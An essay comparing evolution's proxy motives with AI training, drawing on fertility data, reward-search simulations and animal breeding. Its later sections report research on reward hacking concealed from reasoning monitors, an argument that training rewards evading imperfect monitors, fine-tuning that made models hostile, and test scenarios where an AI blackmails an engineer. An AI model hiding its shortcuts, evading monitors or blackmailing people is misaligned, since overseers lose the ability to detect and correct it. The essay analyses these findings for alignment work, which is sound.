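People who use contraception know they are preventing a pregnancy, so they aren't making the beetles' mistake. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that the world's fertility rate was about 2.25 children per woman, down from about five in the 1960s. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the rate that keeps a population stable, and South Korea's rate was about 0.75. Modern contraception can't be the whole cause, since French birth rates began to fall in the late 1700s. Rayo and Robson (2012) point out in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* that fertility fell while incomes rose, and take this as a sign that people readily give up offspring for other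 things.

Having fewer children can increase fitness if more of them survive and do well. But this doesn't seem to explain small families in rich countries. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson followed the descendants of about 14,000 Swedes born in the early twentieth century. They reported in 2012 that people with fewer children had richer, better-educated descendants but fewer of them, even after several generations.

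Selection has had almost no time to respond. Suppose that a gene variant makes people want children more and gives its carriers 10% more of them. For the variant to spread from 1% of the population to half would take

$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.1} \approx 48 \text{ generations}$$

That is over 1,000 years, and the contraceptive pill has existed for only two or three generations. Modern birth rates therefore show that people's existing motives are proxies, but not that selection couldn't produce a stronger desire for children. It is harder to explain why the much longer period before contraception didn't produce a desire for fitness.

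### Four explanations

Barnett and colleagues attribute the use of proxies to the genome's limited bandwidth. If they are right, genomes should lack all motives that take many bits to specify, and more bandwidth should have helped evolution install a desire for fitness. But by the earlier estimates, that desire could take few bits to encode if the brain already had the concept of fitness and there were some way to locate it. The knowledge an animal needs to act on the desire, such as which foods prevent birth defects or how likely a famine is, would take many bits.

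Pope argues that evolution installed proxies because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. Reward circuitry can make people value a concept only if they form it, so selection could not favour circuitry that attached reward to this one. Yudkowsky made a similar point in *Thou Art Godshatter* in 2007, noting that the concept of natural selection was less than two centuries old. The biologist William Hamilton published the modern idea of inclusive fitness only in 1964.

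This explains why people don't desire fitness in the biologist's sense, but it is less convincing for simpler versions of that desire, such as wanting many descendants. People could think about that thousands of years ago. In Genesis, God promises Abraham as many descendants as the stars, and the promise is meant as a reward. Pope accepts that ancestral humans had related concepts and argues that people tend to value those more than fitness itself. That fits the facts fairly well, because most people care a lot about their children and few men try to donate sperm, though there are exceptions, such as a Dutch man who had fathered at least 550 children when a court ordered him to stop donating in 2023. But the explanation doesn't account for why the wish for many descendants is so much weaker and less universal than hunger. In a 2022 study of adults in Michigan, about 22% neither had children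 nor wanted any.

A third explanation, based on Turner's information inaccessibility, is that the genome couldn't have located a concept of fitness even in a brain that had one. Byrnes's predictors get around this problem for many concepts, but only if the predictors have an innate signal to learn from, such as a shout soon after a frown. Increasing one's genetic fitness produces no such signal, because a choice's effects on grandchildren, nieces and nephews may take decades to appear, often after the person has died, and no sense organ detects them. So we should expect innate rewards to attach to learned concepts that come with a prompt cue, such as a friend's approval, and not to fitness.

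The fourth explanation is that a desire for fitness wouldn't have been useful. Proxies may have worked better for animals with short lives and limited knowledge. Unlike the other three, this explanation predicts that evolution would have favored proxies even if the genome had plenty of room and the animal had a good concept of fitness.

| Explanation | What was missing | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
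| Too little bandwidth | Storage, or enough selection to fill it | Genomes lack motives that need many bits, and a wider channel helps |
| No ancestral concept | An idea to attach reward to | People value related things that their ancestors could think about, such as children |
| Information inaccessibility | A way to find the idea in the brain | Rewards attach only to ideas that come with an innate cue |
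| No selective advantage | Any benefit over proxies | Limited learners do better with proxies, and their advantage shrinks as the learner improves |

### Why a limited learner needs proxies

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, ask why people want food and sex when these are only means of producing offspring. Part of their answer is that a person has too few children to learn from. In their example, an asexual individual must choose between two ways of life. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one offspring with probability 1/3. Option B has these probabilities reversed. An individual that cares only about offspring tries each option once, then commits to whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie. The probability that it commits to A is

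$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\right) = \frac{2}{3}$$

An individual that experiments therefore makes the wrong choice a third of the time, while one with an inborn liking for A never does. Leaving aside any offspring from the trials, individuals that like A average 5/3 offspring (about 1.67) and those that experiment average 14/9 (about 1.56). The first group therefore grows relative to the second by a factor of 15/14 per generation. If the two types started out equally common, those with the inborn liking would be about twice as common as the others after ten generations.

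That individual had to learn which option was better from very little data. People can also have a lot of data and misread it. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, model someone deciding whether to accept an opportunity, such as a chance to eat. Let $\Delta$ be how much accepting really changes the chance of surviving to reproduce, and let $\delta$ be the person's own estimate of that change. Selection favours accepting whenever $\Delta > 0$. If the person also gets a pleasure $y$ from the act of eating, measured on the same scale, they accept whenever

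$$y + \delta > 0$$

If a person's estimates are always perfect, $\delta$ equals $\Delta$ and the best value of $y$ is zero. That person should want only to survive and reproduce, and should eat only as a means to those ends. But Samuelson and Swinkels prove that once people make mistakes in processing information, taking some pleasure in the act itself is nearly always better than taking none.

Suppose that after several good years a man thinks extra food won't affect his survival, and that climbing a tree to get it carries a 1% risk of death. His $\delta$ is −0.01, so he stays on the ground. But famines still happen, and the extra fat would actually raise his chance of survival by three percentage points, which makes $\Delta$ +0.02. If he enjoys food enough for $y$ to be 0.03, he climbs. The same pleasure will sometimes lead him to climb for fruit that isn't worth the risk, so selection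 has to balance this mistake against the mistake of passing up food that is.

The model also predicts, less obviously, that the sight of available food should increase the desire for it. A hunter's beliefs about where the animals are this year may be quite reliable, but his belief that famine is unlikely isn't. He should therefore rely on his own judgement about whether to go hunting, but be harder to dissuade from eating once a steak is in front of him. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why people can leave cashews in the pantry but not in a bowl on the table. The prediction fits everyday experience, though psychologists had observed such temptations long before the model existed.

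Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection didn't give people better beliefs because mutations can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, but it is far harder for them to build in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on health. They estimate that a couple of dozen pages could describe basic grammar, while a summary of what we know about nutrition would take thousands. If that is right, limited genomic bandwidth is part of why people lack a desire for fitness, but because it limited innate knowledge. Barnett and colleagues make a different claim, that selection couldn't specify motives precisely.

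These models explain why selection added proxies better than they explain why it left out fitness. In Rayo and Robson's model, the person knows local facts, such as where the prey is, and inherits motives that reflect facts about the ancestral environment. The simplest utility function that always leads to the best choice is

$$U = y + \alpha(x, s)$$

In this equation, $y$ is the number of offspring, adjusted for their quality, and $\alpha$ is an extra reward, dependent on the inherited information $s$, for taking action $x$. Offspring are still part of what the person wants, but the model doesn't require this utility function, since others can produce the same choices. Many people's wish for children might correspond to $y$. Explaining why that wish isn't stronger, or why it doesn't extend to nieces in proportion to shared genes, probably also requires the missing concept or the missing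 signal.

### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested the fourth explanation by simulation in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They used reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent learned only from the reward, while the researchers used a separate measure, fitness, to score its whole life. They then tried thousands of possible rewards to see which gave the agents the highest fitness.

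The agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. One corner held food and another water, and their positions varied from one life to the next. Each time the agent ate, its hunger went away for one step and its fitness rose by one. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and thirst returned with a probability of 10% at each step. Every agent lived for 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards, each made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

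| State of the agent | Best reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A reward based only on fitness would not depend on thirst. Many rewards did better than the best fitness-only reward, and all of them penalised being thirsty while hungry. The best size for this penalty was 0.04, the difference between the first two rows. Some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agents rarely ate. In effect, the search produced thirst as a motive and determined roughly how strong it should be.

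A later experiment produced a much larger gap. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated a bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors. When it ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, but the bird could see a worm only when standing on the same square. It couldn't remember which corridors it had just checked, and it planned as if what it could currently see was all it needed to know. Fitness was the number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps.

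The researchers considered rewards that combined eating with novelty:

$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here $\phi_F$ is 1 just after the bird has eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
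| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that cared only about worms ate about one in its entire life because it got stuck expecting food where it had found some before. A bird with the best reward ate nearly 380 times as many. For that bird, repeating an action it had last taken ten steps earlier was worth about 0.89 (0.989 × 0.9), six times as much as eating. Someone who looked only at what it valued would be unlikely to guess that the researchers were scoring it on how many worms it ate.

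In another experiment, the agents had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes stayed empty for the first half of their lives. The best of 54,000 reward functions made hunger less unpleasant when a box was just opening. Agents with this reward function "played" with the boxes while they were still empty, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. This suggests one reason young animals might enjoy play for its own sake.

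Singh and colleagues chose the bird's limitations, so we can't infer much from its extreme result about how large the advantage is in nature. Their search also included the fitness-based rewards, so the best reward was certain to do at least as well as those. Only the size of the gap and the kind of reward that won are informative. The researchers acknowledge that a simple fitness-based reward would be enough for an agent with a long enough life, a stable environment and a suitable way of representing it. Our ancestors faced varied environments, changing environments and short lifetimes. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* identifies these as three conditions in which searching for a different reward may be especially useful.

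The simulations may even overstate how well fitness works as a reward, because a meal counts towards fitness immediately in these worlds, whereas real fitness depends on births years later. An animal rewarded only for each surviving grandchild would have almost nothing to learn from. But every winning reward still gave some weight to eating, which counted as fitness in those worlds. Like Rayo and Robson's equation, this supports adding proxies to a desire for fitness more than replacing that desire with proxies.

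In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis conclude from this research that, in general, when an agent has limited abilities, its designer can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. The argument gets weaker as the agent's knowledge improves. A modern adult who understands nutrition, statistics and genetics might leave more descendants if they explicitly wanted genetic fitness, but such people are far too recent to have influenced the genome.

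### When a person chooses the target

Selective breeding helps distinguish the explanations, because breeders work through the same genome but choose what to select for. If the genome carries too little information to specify precise motives, breeders should struggle to produce them too.

In 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia, with Lyudmila Trut running the experiment. They began with 130 foxes from fur farms. When the pups were a month old, an experimenter offered them food by hand while trying to stroke them, and repeated the test as they grew up. The researchers usually let no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. By the sixth generation, some pups were so friendly that the researchers had to add a new top class, the elite, for pups that whimpered for attention and licked people, much as dogs do. Trut reported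 these figures in 1999.

| Generation | Share of pups in the elite class |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30 to 35 | 70% to 80% |

Under a simple limit based on the share of animals that breed, selection this strict can add at most about 4.3 bits per generation through the males and 2.3 through the females. Each sex supplies half the genes, so the average is about 3.3 bits per generation, or 33 bits over the first ten. More detailed theory allows for more, but the large change in motive may still have come from very little new information.

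Part of the foxes' tameness seems to have come from a delay in fear. Ordinary fox pups start to fear unfamiliar things at about six weeks, while the tame pups started at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people. If the delay did contribute to tameness, selection didn't have to encode a description of humans, because the pups could learn what humans are like during the extra weeks.

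Kathryn Lord and her colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the foxes in the experiment descended from animals that Canadian fur farmers had been breeding since the late 1800s. Some of those earlier foxes were already friendly, and some had the white patches that people often describe as a by-product of the Siberian selection. Trut and her colleagues disputed how tame the earlier foxes had been. The criticism weakens the popular claim that tameness automatically brings floppy ears and spots more than it weakens the claim that selection made the foxes tamer. But it means Belyaev and Trut were probably concentrating existing gene variants, which is much faster than waiting for new mutations.

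Dogs are a less impressive example than their reputation suggests. Morrill and colleagues (2022) collected surveys from the owners of 18,385 dogs and DNA from 2,155 of them. Breed accounted for only about 9% of the variation in behaviour between individual dogs. If you tried to predict a dog's behaviour, knowing its breed would reduce your typical error by

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - 0.09} \approx 5\%$$

The 9% figure is good evidence against breed stereotypes, but much weaker evidence that determined breeders couldn't control behaviour precisely. Most modern breeds are less than 200 years old, and their breeders have often cared more about looks than behaviour. Breed predicted how readily a dog responds to human direction, which breeders of working dogs did care about, better than it predicted how easily a dog becomes aggressive. Owners also judge behaviour inconsistently, which makes any real difference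 between breeds harder to see.

Breeders can also produce the wrong motive by selecting on the wrong measurement. If they pick the individual hens that lay the most eggs, they may favor hens that outlay their cagemates partly by bullying them. The geneticist William Muir instead selected whole families of hens that shared a cage, and reported in 1996 that their yearly death rate in group cages had fallen from 68% to about 9% within a few generations. He was still breeding for productive hens, but he now used a measurement that reflected the harm they did to each other.

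These cases count against the idea that the genome can't transmit a new social motive quickly, but they don't show that a breeder could produce a desire for something abstract. The foxes came to enjoy human company, which the test measured directly. Nobody has found that they care about human welfare when no human is around. To select for that concern, a breeder would need some way to distinguish it from a liking for attention. The breeding experiments therefore count against only a strong version of the first explanation.

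The essay *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that dog breeders, like AI developers, decide which behaviour to reward and in which situations, whereas natural selection favoured whatever happened to leave more descendants. On that view, it makes more sense to ask how friendly dogs are than whether they want genetic fitness. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods of training AI from human feedback, made a related argument in 2022, suggesting that people who carefully bred animals for both intelligence and friendliness might keep the animals friendly until they were well beyond human ability.

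Dog breeding is a fairer comparison than the usual one with natural selection, but the essay doesn't treat dogs as proof of safety. It imagines superintelligent dogs that replace humans with owners they like better. Dogs have never had the power to do this, so their good behaviour has been tested only in easier conditions.

### Are humans a success by evolution's standard?

Yudkowsky considers the human case a failure because people became clever enough to understand fitness but didn't start to pursue it. In their book, he and Soares add that human tastes for things like ice cream and the sweetener sucralose would have been very hard to predict. But the psychologist Falk Lieder argued in a January 2026 comment on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that these tastes were predictable.

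Tinbergen's experiments suggest that both are partly right. Someone who knew that human taste receptors respond to sugar, and that people can't taste calories, could have guessed that a calorie-free sweetener would sell, but knowing only that selection favoured well-fed humans would not have been enough.

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell rejects Yudkowsky's whole interpretation. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he argues that the proper score for a species is how many copies of its genes exist, and that humans are an enormous success by this standard. He estimates that their score is more than 10,000 times higher than that of a typical great ape species. He considers it unimportant that humans don't think about fitness, because an ape that thought about nothing else would probably have been a bad design. He adds that if intelligence usually broke the link between motives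 and reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that had stopped having children, but we haven't found any.

Critics in the discussion replied that natural selection doesn't favour large populations. It favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals. One of them imagined a gene that helps its carriers to reproduce slightly more than others while making everybody reproduce less. Here is a version with numbers. Let $f$ be the share of a population that carries the gene, and suppose that the average numbers of offspring, compared with a population that lacks it, are

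$$w_{\text{carrier}} = 1.01\,(1 - 0.1f), \qquad w_{\text{other}} = 1 - 0.1f$$

Carriers always have 1% more offspring than their neighbours, so the gene spreads from 1% to 99% of the population in about 920 generations. By the time everyone has it, average fertility has fallen by about 9%, to 1.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.91 of its original level. Selection has caused this decline, and it could go on favouring the gene until the species died out.

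Cannell answered that selection also acts on larger groups, and that populations with too many such genes do badly against others. That happens, but biologists generally think selection between species is much weaker than selection within them. He also said that the exact definition of the score doesn't matter, because humans haven't failed by any reasonable one. His analogy is with the fear that AI will drive humanity extinct, which would correspond to a score of zero. The United Nations expects the human population to keep growing until the 2080s, so low birth rates aren't about to cause extinction.

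Cannell and Yudkowsky are measuring different things. Cannell asks whether human genes have done well, and so far they have. Yudkowsky asks whether people choose what would spread their genes most, given their opportunities, and mostly they don't. Sotala suggests a third standard, whether people still want the particular things that selection favoured, such as sex, children and the respect of others. By that standard humans have changed very little, and a couple who stop at one child are only weighing old desires against each other in new conditions. Birth control isn't entirely new either. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, the anthropologists Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy recorded 141 births, 54 of which had ended in infanticide.

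Sotala's standard is useful for judging how robust a proxy is, but it can't show that the proxy still serves the purpose someone might have chosen it for. The beetles on the bottles also wanted exactly what their ancestors had wanted. Population size is also a poor guide to motives. Human numbers rose quickly in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries mainly because farming, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive. People had wanted food and healthy children long before that, and those desires happened to produce a boom when death rates fell before birth rates did. In many countries the same desires now produce fewer than two children per couple.

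## What the comparison shows about training AI

Optimists about AI emphasise that evolution produced reliable innate drives, while pessimists emphasise that it did not produce a desire for genetic fitness. We cannot infer much about AI from either fact until we know what developers would have to do to reproduce or avoid the same result.

### Simple drives as a reason for hope

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made the optimistic case in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Parents can't adjust a child's synapses, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments. Pope and Belrose find it striking that such crude methods work so well, since most people absorb the values of their culture and treat others decently. They also credit the brain's reward circuitry, which gives nearly everyone empathy for friends,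 parental feelings and a wish for revenge. The signals behind these motives must be simple enough to fit in a genome, and they are easy to trick.

Pope and Belrose argue that developers have much better tools. Developers can read every weight in a network, calculate which changes would produce a desired behaviour, and rerun an experiment as often as they like. They can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the reward. That second network is far too large to fit in a genome. If simple signals are enough to shape humans, Pope and Belrose expect richer ones to be enough for AI systems of roughly human ability.

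Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, replied that this conflates two explanations, one in which adults gradually shape children into kind people and another in which children inherit drives that make them want to fit in and to imitate people they admire. He leans towards the second, and thinks that crediting parents for kind adults is almost as odd as crediting them for four-chambered hearts. If he is right, the success of ordinary upbringing is weak evidence about how well outside training would work on a mind without those drives.

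Byrnes agrees that the drives are simple compared with a large trained network. He guesses that those relevant to AI safety, such as compassion, amount to "probably hundreds of lines of pseudocode" (an informal outline of a program). But nobody knows what those lines are, and he doesn't see why a simple solution should reassure people who haven't found it.

Byrnes thinks RLHF approximates the preferences of human adults, so he would reject an optimist's claim that it might automatically find an approximation to the innate drives. On his theory of laughter, the innate drive involves hormone levels and obscure signals in the hypothalamus, which have little in common with an adult's sense of humour. A network trained on adults' reactions could learn which jokes people like without containing anything that resembles the drive.

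That could be good enough. Byrnes says he might even agree that RLHF captures adult preferences well, but the simplicity of innate drives isn't evidence that it does. The difference could also matter in unfamiliar situations. A drive keeps producing new preferences as a person's circumstances change, so somebody who has never seen a robot can come to feel sorry for one. We need experiments on models to find out whether a model trained on people's existing preferences would extend them in the same way, since evidence from human childhood can't settle it.

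The two sides also assume different kinds of AI. Pope and Belrose argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would tend to dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and use it to improve performance. Byrnes points out that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. He suspects this is because brains edit desires mainly through temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction of reward to match the next one. He considers this much cruder than gradient descent. He expects future AI to learn more like a brain, updating itself continually, so even reading a newspaper would make it slightly different from the system its developers tested.

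Developers could test systems as they continue to learn, though not in every situation they will encounter. Byrnes finds many of the optimistic claims and many of the pessimistic ones plausible for AI trained like the language models of 2023. Companies have since relied more on reinforcement learning, so neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic account fully fits today's models.

### Writing a reward function on purpose

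Byrnes has tried to work out some of the missing lines. His 2025 essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* calls for a new research area. He uses "reward function" to mean something built from signals inside the system, as in a brain, rather than a prize the system finds in its environment. In another essay that year, he argued that a reward based only on what an AI visibly does will tend to teach it to avoid getting caught. Humans, by contrast, can feel ashamed of things nobody will ever discover.

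*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) describes four months of work on basing an AI design on human social drives. Byrnes imagines that developers already have a powerful brain-like AI that lies and cheats to get reward, and they ask him what code to write instead. He would start with two ingredients from his theory of social instincts. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" works the same way when the friend's feelings are about you, and he thinks it grows into pride in being an honest or helpful person. He would leave out the reversed versions, which make people enjoy an enemy's pain or pick fights.

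Byrnes lists many things that could go wrong. An AI with sympathy alone might keep everybody permanently drugged and blissful. Approval Reward should push against this by making the AI respect people's wishes. But human honesty may depend partly on a fear of getting caught, which a very powerful AI wouldn't have. The AI might also ignore people as people ignore bacteria, or sympathize with the wrong things and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. It might learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because seeming honest predicts a person's immediate reaction better than being honest does.

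The balance between the ingredients is another open problem. Very weak sympathy would do nothing and very strong sympathy would override every other motive, so Byrnes reasons that some range in between should work, but he doesn't know where it is. The right strength might take only three or four bits to write down, but human drives are of limited help in choosing it. They produce their usual results in a human body, among other humans of similar power, and an AI would be in a very different position.

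### Short descriptions and long searches

Suppose that the right reward function is 300 lines long and that each line takes 50 bits to specify:

$$300 \times 50 = 15{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

A 15,000-bit program would be less than 0.004% of the working estimate for the human genome. But if developers could learn only whether a complete program worked, they would have about $2^{15{,}000}$ candidates to search, a number with more than 4,500 digits. If every correct piece improved a score, and each trial supplied one bit of information about what to keep, about 15,000 trials would be enough. The program is the same length in both cases, but the second search is feasible because its score rises for partly correct answers and measures the right thing.

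Evolution had such a score. A mouse slightly more attracted to its pups would lose slightly fewer of them. It also had an enormous number of trials. With 20 million generations since the first placental mammals, and a population of 10,000 in each, a single lineage would have had

$$2 \times 10^{7} \times 10^{4} = 2 \times 10^{11} \text{ lives}$$

Each of those 200 billion lives was a test under real conditions. Individuals that failed left fewer descendants, whether or not anyone understood what had gone wrong.

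AI systems may be able to run some of the trials for developers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in another model. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and used its scores on safety tests to improve the method. Running 200 billion such trials would take a million chips about 11 years, but the agents needed far fewer because they had reasons for choosing their methods instead of mutating them at random.

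The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The same methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with human ideas made no difference. This is good evidence that when developers have a usable score, they can search much more efficiently than evolution did.

However, Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests already measure. In its summary of the work, Anthropic acknowledges that these tests are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that the team didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Byrnes's problem is harder to test. Nobody can safely check whether an AI would stay kind once it could overpower everyone, because an AI that failed couldn't be discarded as an unsuccessful mouse can. Developers have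 to use weaker systems or simulated situations and hope that the results carry over.

### What developers have that evolution lacked

Developers can look for mistakes before they happen. If they suspect that a model's idea of kindness has a flaw like the gull chicks' preference for striped rods, they can create a case that would expose the flaw and train the model to respond correctly. This works only for flaws that a person or an AI thinks to test for.

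Language models also learn about promises, cruelty and human welfare from human writing before anyone trains them to behave well. If humans lack a desire for fitness because their ancestors had no concept of it, that explanation doesn't apply to an AI that already has the concept its developers care about. The developers still have to connect that concept to the model's motives.

Developers can make the connection by searching the trained network for the concept, which no genome can do with a brain. Byrnes tentatively favours this approach. His AI would watch many videos of people and form its own concepts of their emotions. Its programmers would then find and label those concepts so that the reward function could refer to them.

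Inspection may not be good enough for this. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a short reply to Pope and Belrose, describes a huge gap between having a network's weights and understanding them, and gives the slow pace of research as a reason for less hope. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that his team at Anthropic now concentrates on present-day problems because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, so researchers need methods that examine its internal activity directly.

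### More bandwidth with a misdirected signal

Selection gets a noisy signal, since good animals often die of bad luck. A wider channel helps with noise. If $n$ is the number of independent measurements, $v$ is the random variation in each, and $b$ is a consistent error in what they measure, the expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{v}{n}$$

With $v = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, raising $n$ from 10 to 1,000 cuts the error from 0.19 to about 0.09. Raising $n$ further cannot bring it below 0.09, because the remaining error comes from measuring the wrong thing. Correcting every weight separately does not remove this error either, since all the corrections come from the same faulty measurement.

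Google had an accident of this kind, which Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, used to explain why the company doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A penalty for reward hacking, or getting a high score through shortcuts that the designers didn't intend, had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. The full safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), analyses a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

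| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of its solutions that suggest hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that it didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model talked about hacking much less but probably did more of it. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

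This was one small run, and the features that suggest hacking are an imperfect sign of it. But the run shows why per-parameter gradients don't guarantee good motives. Training reduced what the penalty detected, which was largely the model's openness about its shortcuts.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that the error can also grow during training. He considers an AI that earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In a simple version, breaking the rule earns an extra $g$, the monitor catches it with probability $p$, and the penalty is $c$. Breaking the rule then pays whenever

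$$g > p\,c$$

Let $g$ be 1 and $c$ be 10. If the monitor catches 20% of violations, each violation lowers the AI's reward by 1 on average. If the AI learns to evade the monitor until it catches only 5%, each violation raises the AI's reward by 0.5 on average. A better monitor raises $p$ again, but further training rewards the AI for evading that one too. Baum concludes that more training can make an AI less safe, and that the AI may come to treat safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence of what people want.

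His argument is about incentives, so it doesn't show how often a real model will discover such violations, or whether earlier training will stop it from trying them. It still exposes a gap in Pope and Belrose's claim about secret plans. Gradient descent tends to remove circuitry that lowers the reward, but it will strengthen a hidden motive that raises the reward and may leave alone one that has no effect on it.

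### Small changes with wide effects

Several recent experiments suggest that a change in an AI's behavior can have a very short description. In 2025, Jan Betley and his colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. On a set of unrelated questions, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including praise for AI enslaving humans.

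Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and their colleagues got a similar effect later that year from a much smaller change. They trained a model of nearly 15 billion parameters on bad medical advice, but froze all of its original weights and adjusted only a small add-on in one layer. It consisted of two lists of numbers, one to detect a pattern in the layer's activity and one to determine what to add in response:

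$$13{,}824 + 5{,}120 = 18{,}944 \text{ numbers}$$

At 16 bits each, that is about 300,000 bits, or 38 kilobytes. The add-on was enough to make the model give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to medicine.

In 2026, John Morris and his colleagues used reinforcement learning to adjust just 13 numbers, or 208 bits, in a model with several billion parameters. The model then answered 91% of a standard set of school maths problems correctly. This training improved a skill rather than a motive, and the model must have had most of that skill already. When they trained the model to imitate worked solutions instead, it needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

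As with the burrowing mice, a small edit can have a large effect because it redirects existing machinery. But Betley hadn't set out to make a model hostile, and the experts his team asked beforehand didn't predict the results. Soligo and her colleagues later made a model give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour in other areas. Behaving badly in general fitted the training data more efficiently and was more stable than giving bad advice only about medicine. How far the change spread depended on the concepts the model already had, which the researchers hadn't chosen.

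Good behaviour can spread too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests. The tests used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could protect itself or reach its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer.

| Training data | Amount of text, in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour |
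|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also giving good reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. It also did better on a separate, broader assessment, whereas training on test-like dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour in audits that looked for other problems. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

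Other training used no examples of the desired behaviour, only documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and it cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs, and that the new stories changed how it predicts an AI will behave. In line with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude.

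Lindsey, who works at the same company, was less optimistic seven months later, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues worked with older models and found several methods that generalised badly before they found one that generalised well. But given Lindsey's assessment, it is risky to treat their best result as typical.

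The size of the channel doesn't explain this pattern. Fewer than 19,000 numbers were enough to spread bad behaviour widely, while tens of millions of tokens of good examples produced improvements limited to situations similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation that reasons generalise better than actions fits their own results, but it doesn't obviously fit the medical results, where the training data contained only bad advice. Nobody yet has a theory that reliably predicts how widely the effects of training will spread.

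### Differences that remain without bandwidth

If we discount limited bandwidth, most of the other differences between evolution and gradient descent remain, and some of them favour evolution.

| Difference from evolution | Effect for developers |
|---|---|
| Training changes the network itself, while selection changed genes that set up a learner | Helps, but less if the AI develops its values from a reward function, as a brain does |
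| The model already has concepts such as human welfare | Helps, if training connects them to its motives |
| Developers choose the target and can invent tests | Helps, if they can measure what they want |
| Developers can inspect, copy and reset a network | Helps, as far as they understand what they see |
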